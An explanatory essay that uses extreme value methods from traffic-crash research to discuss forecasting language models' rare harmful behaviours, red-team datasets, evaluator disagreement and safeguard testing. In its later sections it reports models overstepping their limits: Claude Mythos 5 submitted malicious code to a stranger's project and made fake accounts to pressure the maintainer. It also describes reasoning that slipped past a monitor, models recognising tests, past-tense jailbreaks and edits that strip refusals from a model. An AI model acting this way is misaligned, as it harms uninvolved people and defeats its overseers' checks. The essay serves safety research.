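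Analysts can collect extremes by taking the largest value from each block of time or every value above a high threshold. In the second approach, the amounts by which values exceed the threshold follow a related curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, with the same shape parameter.

Both results hold in the limit, so they become more accurate as the threshold rises or the blocks get longer, but they don't specify how high or how long is enough. The standard versions also assume that the cases are independent and come from a single distribution. Extending the curve beyond the data requires a further assumption, which *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) describes as the process being smooth enough to extend to unobserved levels. For example, forty years of data on rainfall floods can support an estimate of a worse rainfall flood, but they contain no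 information about the flood that would follow if a dam upstream gave way.

### From traffic conflicts to crashes

Time to collision is how long two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. A car that is 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 10 metres a second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The figure rises if the driver brakes and reaches zero if the cars crash. Researchers count an encounter as a traffic conflict if its lowest time to collision is below a threshold, often 1.5 seconds. This puts conflicts and crashes on one scale, with crashes at zero.

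For a threshold of u seconds, the generalised Pareto distribution gives

P(crash, given a conflict) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where the scale σ, also in seconds, sets how quickly conflicts thin out towards zero. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−u/σ). When 1 + ξu/σ is zero or negative, the tail ends before it reaches a crash and the probability is zero. The table uses a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.4.

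| Shape parameter ξ | Calculation | Chance that a conflict is a crash | Crashes in 10,000 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exp(−3.75) | 2.4% | 235 |
| −0.1 | 0.625¹⁰ | 0.9% | 91 |
| −0.2 | 0.25⁵ | 0.1% | 10 |
| −0.3 | Tail ends at 0.17 seconds | 0% | 0 |

Small changes in the shape parameter can therefore determine whether a junction looks dangerous or crashes there look impossible. The data seldom determine the parameter that precisely. With 100 conflicts, an estimate of −0.1 has a standard error of about 0.09, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.08. If the scale stays at 0.4, the chance that a conflict is a crash could range from zero to nearly 4%.

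### Forecasts compared with real crashes

Cavadas and colleagues tested whether near misses could predict collisions, using 100 volunteers who overtook other cars on two-lane roads in a driving simulator. The experiment produced 1,287 completed overtakes, nine head-on collisions and two rear-end collisions with the car being passed. The researchers left the collisions out of the data and fitted extreme value curves to the nearest misses. They forecast that 1.95% of overtakes with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would end in a head-on collision, and the actual figure was 1.91%. For rear-end collisions, the forecast was 0.33% of close cases and the actual figure was 0.41%.

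The agreement is encouraging but less exact than it looks. Nine collisions are compatible with a true rate between about 0.7% and 3.1%, and an estimate based on two collisions is even less certain. The test also wasn't entirely blind, because for rear-end collisions the researchers chose a way of normalising the data that had predicted better.

Real junctions are a harder test. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 hours of video from three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia. It measures post-encroachment time, the gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next arriving there, which is also zero in a crash. The paper focuses mainly on choosing the threshold for which encounters count as conflicts. If the threshold is too lenient, ordinary encounters distort the tail, and if it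 is too strict, too few conflicts remain to fit a curve.

Analysts usually pick the threshold by looking at plots for a range of thresholds where the estimates are stable. Yue and colleagues compared this method with quantile regression, which lets the threshold vary with traffic, and with their own hybrid model. The hybrid model fits one curve to ordinary conflicts and another to extreme ones, and estimates the threshold where the two curves meet. The table shows rear-end crashes per year. Its hybrid model results use a lognormal curve for ordinary conflicts.

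| | 72 Ave and 128 St | 72 Ave and 132 St | Fraser Hwy and 168 St |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual crashes | 4.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Forecast, threshold from plots | 23.8 | 0.2 | 357.2 |
| Forecast, quantile regression | 44.1 | 6.5 | 198.8 |
| Forecast, hybrid model | 5.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

At the third junction, the forecast ranges from 3.5 to 357 crashes a year depending on how the analyst sets the threshold. The hybrid model's forecasts are close at all three junctions, but its 95% interval for the third runs from zero to 38 crashes a year. The model's forecasts also depend on the curve used for the ordinary conflicts, which are not supposed to affect the tail. With a gamma curve instead of a lognormal one, the forecast for the third junction is 130.5 crashes a year.

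Only junctions that already exist can be filmed. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) therefore tried to forecast crashes from simulated traffic, so that engineers could compare designs before building anything. They simulated five junctions in Leeds for five separate hours each. One version of the simulation used a standard rule-based driver model, and the other used one trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They compared the forecasts with police records for 2021 to 2023.

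The researchers fitted each simulated hour of conflicts from the trained model separately and averaged the forecasts. The averages fell within the 95% range around the actual crash rate at all five junctions. When the researchers instead pooled the five hours before fitting, only three of the five forecasts fell within the range. At one junction, the two procedures gave 1.79 and 0.01 crashes a year from the same simulated traffic. The rule-based model produced no usable forecasts.

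The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Each junction had only one to eight crashes in three years, so the ranges are wide, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five ranges. But choosing that guess requires crash records, while the forecasts came close to the right rate using only conflicts.

Some papers never compare their forecasts with actual crashes. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) studied 28 sites on a Miami boulevard and defined crash risk as the chance that time to collision falls below a critical value. Its model predicted this risk well, but the result doesn't show how many of those close encounters would become crashes.

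### Forecasting a chatbot's worst query

A language model's developer faces a similar gap between testing and use. An evaluation might include 1,000 queries, while a deployed model receives billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts the worst query in deployment from a much smaller test. It measures how close each query comes to causing harm using elicitation probabilities, the kind that Angell and colleagues estimate by importance sampling.

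The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

It then assumes that the scores have a Gumbel tail, so the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top query in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method forecasts that each further tenfold increase in queries will shrink it by a third again.

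| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 100%. If the probability itself kept rising a hundredfold each time, it would reach 100% at 100,000 queries and exceed it after that, which is impossible. The forecast is sensitive to the points it starts from. If the top query in 1,000 had been a third as likely to produce harm, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3%, and if it had been three times as likely, the forecast would be about 6%.

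Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel shape partly by analogy with training language models, where prediction error falls along a similarly regular curve as computing power increases. Taking the worst of a larger number of queries is also a kind of search, so its results might improve in the same way. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the line stays straight.

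To test it, they chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model without safety training write 100,000 queries about each. They removed queries that gave away the answer. For four Claude models, they measured the probability that each query would produce one particular sentence of harmful instructions. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

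On average, the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. They came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000. A simpler method, which fits a lognormal distribution to all the elicitation probabilities instead of a line to the top ten scores, was wrong by an average of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250.

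The direction of the error matters too, because a developer who underestimates the risk may release a dangerous model. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal method.

The probability of one exact sentence is a narrow measure, since a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. On questions where no prompt in the evaluation had yet made the bad answer the more likely one, their forecasts were off by an average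 factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the lognormal method.

None of these tests covered forecasts to more than 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation used. A forecast from 1,000 queries to ten billion would extend to ten million times as many.

### A mechanism that the sample missed

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses where the error in these forecasts comes from. Some of it is noise, which differs between models only in size. When the forecast uses a line fitted through the top ten scores, noise tends to make it too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Curvature in the tail can also make the forecast too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the evaluation happens to lack a rare kind of input, because the forecast is then too low.

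Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompts, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. If the model's behaviour on common prompts carries no information about its behaviour on these rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can forecast the failures.

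Under the zero-failure bound, a kind of query that never appeared in 1,000 randomly chosen queries could still make up as many as 3 in every 1,000. A deployment of 100,000 queries could then contain 300 of them, and the line through the top ten scores would give no information about any of them.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on prompts that users had sent to chatbots and a filter had marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one case, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They had picked that case to illustrate a large error, but eight of the 40 test sets had larger underestimates.

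They change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small mock evaluation and a large mock deployment, and adjust the model until its results on the first predict its results on the second. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated grid with rare traps. A gentler version of the training typically improved the forecasts for the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.3. The model can only learn from rare kinds of input if the mock deployment contains them, so there is little reason to expect the method to work for a hazard that nobody has thought to include.

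### Drivers who never brake

Extrapolation also fails when severe events are not extreme versions of mild ones. Road researchers often identify near-crashes by the driver's response. *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) uses a large American study of everyday driving, which defines a near-crash as a conflict that requires a quick, severe evasive manoeuvre. The study recorded 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes. *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020) deletes events without such a manoeuvre, which left 3,374 events from 30 days of driving, including one crash.

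These records describe drivers who noticed the danger. Suppose a million cars a year approach the queue at a junction, and one driver in 100,000 is looking at a phone and never brakes. Such drivers cause about ten crashes a year. A team that films 1,000 cars has a 99% chance of seeing none of these drivers. If the attentive drivers' conflicts give a shape parameter of −0.3, as in the last row of the earlier table, the team will forecast no crashes.

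*Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) offers a reason for more optimism, arguing that a rear-end near-crash easily becomes a crash if the driver behind reacts later or brakes less hard. That is plausible for a driver who is half a second late, but a sleeping driver differs from one who is awake in more than reaction time. The paper also adds to its data only near-crashes that resemble a recorded crash, so its method needs some crashes to begin with. Head-on collisions while overtaking may suit extrapolation better, because drivers make the same mistake whether they misjudge a gap by a little or a lot.

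The Leeds simulations give more direct evidence that a model can produce realistic conflicts but unrealistic crashes. Liu and colleagues also counted the crashes in the traffic simulated by the trained model. At one junction there were 27 in five hours, which scales up to 47,304 a year, compared with an actual rate of 2.67 a year. At others there were none. The crashes were unrealistic because the model had learned from many real conflicts but few if any real crashes.

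### Changed conditions and adaptive attackers

A fitted tail describes the conditions during data collection. In the earlier example with a shape parameter of −0.2, 0.1% of conflicts are crashes. If rain made close encounters more common and raised the scale from 0.4 to 0.5, that share would rise tenfold to 1%. A forecast based on a few hours of filming in dry weather can't include that change.

The same measurement can also indicate different levels of danger in different situations. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) points out that a time to collision of 3 seconds may be dangerous between cars speeding along a motorway but harmless when drivers are cooperating in a lane change. A gap of 2 seconds may be risky for cars crossing each other's paths but normal for cyclists. A curve fitted to one kind of traffic may therefore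 be misleading when applied to another.

Analysts can let the fitted curve vary with conditions they have recorded. Cavadas and colleagues improved their forecasts of head-on collisions by including the speed of the car in front, how sharply the road curved and the driver's gender. This doesn't help with conditions that nobody recorded or that never varied during the study.

For language models, Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. But people may start using a model for new purposes once they learn what it can do. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change an elicitation probability by several powers of ten.

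Attackers deliberately change the distribution of queries. In Jones and colleagues' tests, a model wrote all the queries in advance. A real attacker reads each reply and revises the next attempt, so the attempts are not random draws, and the ten-thousandth may be far more effective than any sample of first attempts would suggest.

The tail also depends on the attacker. Jones and colleagues compared queries written by two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one of their examples, Sonnet's worst query was more dangerous than Haiku's, and the danger rose faster as the number of queries grew. A developer who fitted the line to Haiku's queries would have underestimated the danger from an attacker who used Sonnet.

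The forecasts still helped somewhat in choosing between attackers. They were right 63% of the time about which model would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%.

### What the diagnostics can detect

Analysts can check a fitted tail in several ways. A mean residual life plot shows, for each possible threshold, the average amount by which cases exceed it. If the tail is generalised Pareto, the points form a straight line. A stability plot shows whether the estimated parameters stay constant as the threshold moves. Both can reveal a threshold that lets in too many ordinary cases, but reading them takes judgement. For one of the Surrey junctions, the mean residual life plot looked nearly straight for thresholds between 0.5 and 4 seconds. The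 stability plots narrowed the choice to between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds, and Yue and colleagues chose 0.9. The resulting forecast was five times the actual number of crashes.

A close fit to the observed conflicts doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. Yue and colleagues measured the gap between the observed distribution and each fitted one. Quantile regression had the smallest gap at all three junctions, yet its forecasts were roughly 9 to 60 times too high. Most of the data lie far from a crash, so a curve can match them very well and still be wrong about crashes.

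Standard estimates are invalid when the shape parameter is below −1. This happened at four of the five Leeds junctions with the rule-based drivers, probably because those drivers produced clumps of nearly identical conflicts instead of a smooth range. Checking for this exposed the unrealistic data, but realistic data from a road with a few sleeping drivers would pass the check.

Confidence intervals are useful when they include the uncertainty about the shape parameter. Yue and colleagues' intervals run up to hundreds of crashes a year for some methods, which shows that the central figure is unreliable. Cavadas and colleagues give an interval of 1.92% to 1.98% for their head-on forecast. That can't include the uncertainty about the shape parameter, because changing the parameter by one standard error changes the forecast by roughly half. Even an interval that includes this uncertainty assumes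 that the chosen curve continues beyond the data.

A better test is to hide the worst cases and forecast them from the rest. An analyst could fit a curve to conflicts between 1 and 1.5 seconds and predict how many will fall below half a second, or fit a line to 1,000 queries and check it against 100,000. This can reveal curvature, or a rare kind of input if the larger set contains it. Schwarzer and Niekum's results on toxic prompts show that a forecast can fail such a test even when it extends only a short distance beyond the data. Passing the test is evidence about the range tested, but the test cannot detect a mechanism that begins further out.

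Researchers need to know how severe events happen to tell whether they belong on the same curve as mild ones. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) cites two requirements from earlier work on near-crashes: they should have causes similar to those of crashes, and their frequency should be strongly correlated with that of crashes. Researchers can check the correlation only if they have a record of crashes. Even then, *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) warns that the correlation changes with the setting and the threshold used to define a conflict, such as a near-crash, so conflicts are better for ranking dangers than for measuring absolute risk. If a disaster has never happened, researchers can examine only its possible causes, by tracing how the system could fail and checking whether each route to failure passes through the mild events on record.

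Some changes become visible only after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among queries as they arrive and updating the forecast. This would detect a gradual shift in how people use a model, but a new kind of attack would show up only after somebody had tried it, which is too late to prevent the first attempt if it succeeds.

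## Red-team datasets and the safeguards built on them

Any forecast of a language model's worst reply depends on which queries the evaluation contains. Many of these queries come from red-team datasets, which are collections of prompts or scenarios written to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Developers use these datasets to test models and to train safeguards. The datasets partly make up for the shortage of recorded disasters, because their makers can write a dangerous request before anyone sends it. But people can include only the dangers they think of, and many of those never appear in the published data.

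### How a dataset is made

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier work and interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets. Fifteen were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed to take part, so the interviews mostly describe academic work.

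Dataset makers first have to decide what counts as harm. Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing datasets and often inherited their harm categories. One drew on BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories. Another considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category in a published taxonomy. But a harm that the taxonomy's creators never imagined would be missing from both the taxonomy and the dataset.

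Building a new dataset from scratch doesn't solve this. One team building a dataset about social stigmas asked people for examples and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another interviewee studied real users' attempts to break a chatbot and sorted them into six types, instead of starting from a list. That approach can reveal an attack the researcher didn't expect, but only if some user has already tried it. None of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although one said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional.

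The prompts are often repetitive. One interviewee found more than 100 harmful actions in BeaverTails, but most of the sentences reworded the same action. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked on single messages, not conversations. In a conversation, a user can approach a harmful answer gradually through messages that each look innocent, and a dataset of single messages contains no examples of this. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a test in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five exchanges in English.

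Some tests are illegal or too dangerous to run in full. A red teamer can ask a model how to build a bomb, but can't build it to see whether the instructions work. Even asking can break a provider's rules. OpenAI banned one interviewee's lab from its API because its red-teaming violated the terms of use. Providers' filters also affect what researchers ask. Kaur describes a 2,100-question Chinese subset of the benchmark SafetyBench, whose makers removed items with highly sensitive keywords so that commercial models would process the rest. The removed questions may have been among the most useful.

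People who reuse a dataset often remove more examples from it. One interviewee dropped 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, because he disagreed with their labels. Another used one classifier to find adversarial prompts in real conversations, then kept only those whose replies a second classifier labeled harmful.

Filtering of this kind produces survivorship bias. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 harmful conversations involve false medical advice, and that the filter flags 20% of those and 90% of the others. If only flagged conversations are kept, 830 remain and 20 of them involve false medical advice, so that harm's share of the data falls from 10% to 2.4%. A safeguard trained on the filtered data will probably miss much of the same false medical advice, and scoring the safeguard with the same filter won't reveal the problem.

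The most effective attacks may never enter a public dataset. Attackers have little reason to publish a method that still works, and companies often keep their own red teaming confidential. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

Other harms go unrecorded because a list of prompts can't represent them. For example, no set of prompts would reveal that a hospital had connected an otherwise safe chatbot to the wrong patient's records. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming, which began as a way of challenging military plans, has narrowed to a search for flaws in finished models. They want red teams to start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI and how the parts might interact.

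### What the labels measure

The labels in a red-team dataset describe how harmful a text looks, not what happened to anyone who used it. The chance of actual harm from a query is a product of several factors:

chance of harm = chance of a bad reply × chance that someone acts on it × chance that doing so causes harm

Red-team data can help estimate the first factor but contain almost no information about the other two. Some scoring rules will count a model's reply to a request for bomb-making instructions as harmful even if the steps are fictional and don't work. The same rules may pass a polite answer that recommends a fatal dose to a patient.

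Researchers usually summarise results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (November 2026). Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the scoring model.

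Wan and colleagues then applied eight common evaluators to the same replies. They ran an automated attack on two older open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using the 520 requests in AdvBench. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies under a written guideline and judged 48 harmful. The eight evaluators agreed on 928 replies but split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. The table shows four of the evaluators.

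| Evaluator | Replies counted as harmful | Harmful replies missed, out of 48 | Other replies counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 35 | 45 |

The researcher judged 48 replies harmful. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58, the closest of the four totals, but only 13 of those were among the 48. Of the 35 it missed, 23 were answers to requests for misinformation, for which it has no category. It also scores a reply without the request, so it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

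The choice of evaluator can reverse a comparison between models. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% of Llama-2's replies as harmful and 1.9% of Llama-3's, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI Moderation flagged 3.5% of Llama-2's and 7.7% of Llama-3's. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%.

Those labels also record one annotator's judgments rather than actual harm. Under the guideline, instructions for weapons or hacking counted as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly do damage. The annotator couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a reference point, not as the truth. Their experiment covered only English prompts from one dataset, so evaluators might agree more or less often on other material.

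### How far benchmarks are from ordinary use

Even perfect labels would describe only the prompts in the dataset. Kaur tested how closely such prompts resemble real use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. One measure of similarity was based on the words two texts shared, with more weight on rare words. The other used a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together.

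| | Similarity by shared words | Similarity by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts compared with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts compared with user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to real user queries. On two other measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the user queries. Doing well on both benchmarks doesn't show that a model will do well on prompts that differ from those in either.

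The queries came from a public collection of ordinary chatbot use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. A set of harmful requests should differ from ordinary conversation, and it might still resemble what attackers send. Text similarity is also a poor measure of danger. A question about killing a frozen computer program shares words with a question about killing a person, while two requests for the same poison may share almost no words.

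### Why a clean test needs a linking assumption

The more basic problem doesn't depend on any measure of distance. A model's harm rate is the share of inputs on which it causes harm, and its rate on test inputs doesn't determine its rate on real ones, because the inputs that lead to harm may be almost absent from the test but common in use.

Suppose a model is harmless in English but gives dangerous answers to every question in another language. A tester sends it 10,000 English prompts and finds no harm. The zero-failure bound correctly puts the harm rate for such prompts below about 3 in 10,000. If the developer releases the model in a country where everyone uses the other language, the harm rate there is 100%. Testing a million more English prompts would lower the bound but wouldn't change the harm rate in that country.

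To get from the test to real use, the tester needs an assumption that links them. One possibility is that no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, except for a share ε of real inputs that the test doesn't cover. Since every uncovered input might cause harm,

harm rate in use ≤ k × harm rate in the test + ε

With 10,000 clean prompts, k = 20 and ε = 1%, the upper bound on the harm rate in use is about 0.6% + 1%, or 1.6%. Unlimited further testing on the same kinds of prompt would lower it only to 1%. The developer has to justify k and ε with information about users. They can't get these values from the average similarities that Kaur measured, because two collections can have similar averages even if one contains a rare and dangerous kind of request that the other lacks.

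An alternative is to assume that a safeguard has learned something general about harm, so its behaviour on familiar prompts carries over to unfamiliar ones. Researchers can partly test this assumption.

### Testing safeguards on attacks they haven't seen

Developers can use red-team data to train a model to refuse harmful requests, or to train a separate classifier that blocks them. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Kaur distinguishes safeguards that have learned to refuse particular wordings from those that have learned to avoid the underlying harm, and recommends reporting the difference in attack success between known and new families of attack.

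Measuring that gap requires keeping a whole family out of the training data rather than splitting the prompts at random. If a dataset contains 25 rewordings of each request and a researcher sets aside a fifth of the prompts at random, almost every test prompt will have a rewording in the training set, so a safeguard could score well by memorizing requests.

Refusal training can fail when a harmful request is reworded only slightly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned harmful requests into questions about the past. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% when the researchers could try 20 rewordings of each. Some of the increase comes from the extra attempts, but a model that had learned to avoid the harm itself should have resisted better. Once the attack was known, adding past-tense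 examples to the training data of another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, made it resist the attack.

Classifiers have done better on unseen attacks, though not as well as on familiar ones. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues took one example of each of several attack strategies, had a language model generate many similar ones, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier cut the success rate of attacks using those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks from outside the training distribution by a factor of more than 15.

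Synthetic examples also let developers train on dangers that hardly appear in real records. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, mostly about chemical weapons. Language models used the rules to generate training conversations, including versions in other languages and in the style of known attacks. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

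Both the training conversations and the test attacks came from language models, so the 4.4% partly measures how well one set of generated text prepares a classifier for another. Anthropic ran a harder test with human attackers in February 2025, when it invited the public to get answers to eight forbidden questions from a protected model. The classifiers made attacks much harder, but four of the 339 participants succeeded on all eight questions.

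Results for probes are mixed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations that could lead to serious harm. On real conversations from other sources, the probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, using roughly a millionth of the computing power. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained to detect malicious requests did poorly on unfamiliar data. These probes had mostly learned trigger words and the typical form of an instruction, and counting short sequences of words worked about as well as reading the model's activations.

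These experiments withheld attacks or sources of data, but somebody had already named the harm. Nobody can run the same test on a harm that nobody has imagined. The nearest substitute is to remove a known category from training and see whether the safeguard still catches it. OpenAI Moderation's misses on misinformation suggest that a safeguard can overlook harms when it lacks a category for them, although Wan and colleagues compared finished evaluators and did not run a training experiment. Safeguards can also miss harms in a named category. Of the 16 harmful Llama-3 replies that the HarmBench classifier missed, 14 answered requests for fake news, fake reviews and similar content.

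A safeguard can also be easy to remove. Wan and colleagues tested a second attack, which edits a model's internals to suppress refusals. Its measured success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first attack's, depending on the model and the evaluator. The attack requires access to the model's weights, but the result suggests that refusal in these two models relied on a narrow part of the network.

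### Mythos 5 in words and actions

Safeguards that work when a model answers questions may also fail when it carries out tasks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

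That October, the institute's researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They returned the model to the point just before it submitted the code, with a simulator in place of the internet. They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications that stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

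With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25. Five other models also often attacked when, if asked, they said that doing so would hurt real people. For some of them, the gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

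A dataset of direct questions would therefore have made Mythos 5 look much safer than a test of its actions did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to questions, but they didn't have enough detail about the training to check. Published red-team datasets consist mostly of single messages, so such a gap would be easy to miss.

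The same behaviour can get past a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. It cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files, and the 2026 date, though that was the correct date. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, which found that the company's monitor probably wouldn't have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

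A monitor's clean record is only as informative as the monitor's ability to recognise incidents. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests, Anthropic searched its evaluation transcripts for others. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence against further incidents of a kind Claude can recognise, but weaker evidence against any that come with a convincing excuse.

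### When a model recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why runs stopped short of an attack.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
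|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
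| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have clean records, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, such as the difficulty of the attack, so it might attack more often when the attack is easier. Opus 4.8's low rate is also doubtful, because it ran out of memory for text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further in a longer test.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often and mostly gave the right reason for stopping. They also raised the possibility much more often that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues so can't tell how much of the fall in attacks from 60% comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

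A short calculation shows why it matters so much whether a model recognises a test. Suppose a dangerous model attacks in 60% of runs if it doesn't recognise the test and never attacks if it does. If it recognises the test with probability w, its probability of a clean run is 1 − 0.6 × (1 − w). A safe model always has a clean run, so the dangerous model's probability of a clean record is also the likelihood ratio for that record between a dangerous model and a safe one.

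| Chance that the model recognises the test | Likelihood ratio after 10 clean runs | Likelihood ratio after 100 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | Practically 0 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.002 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

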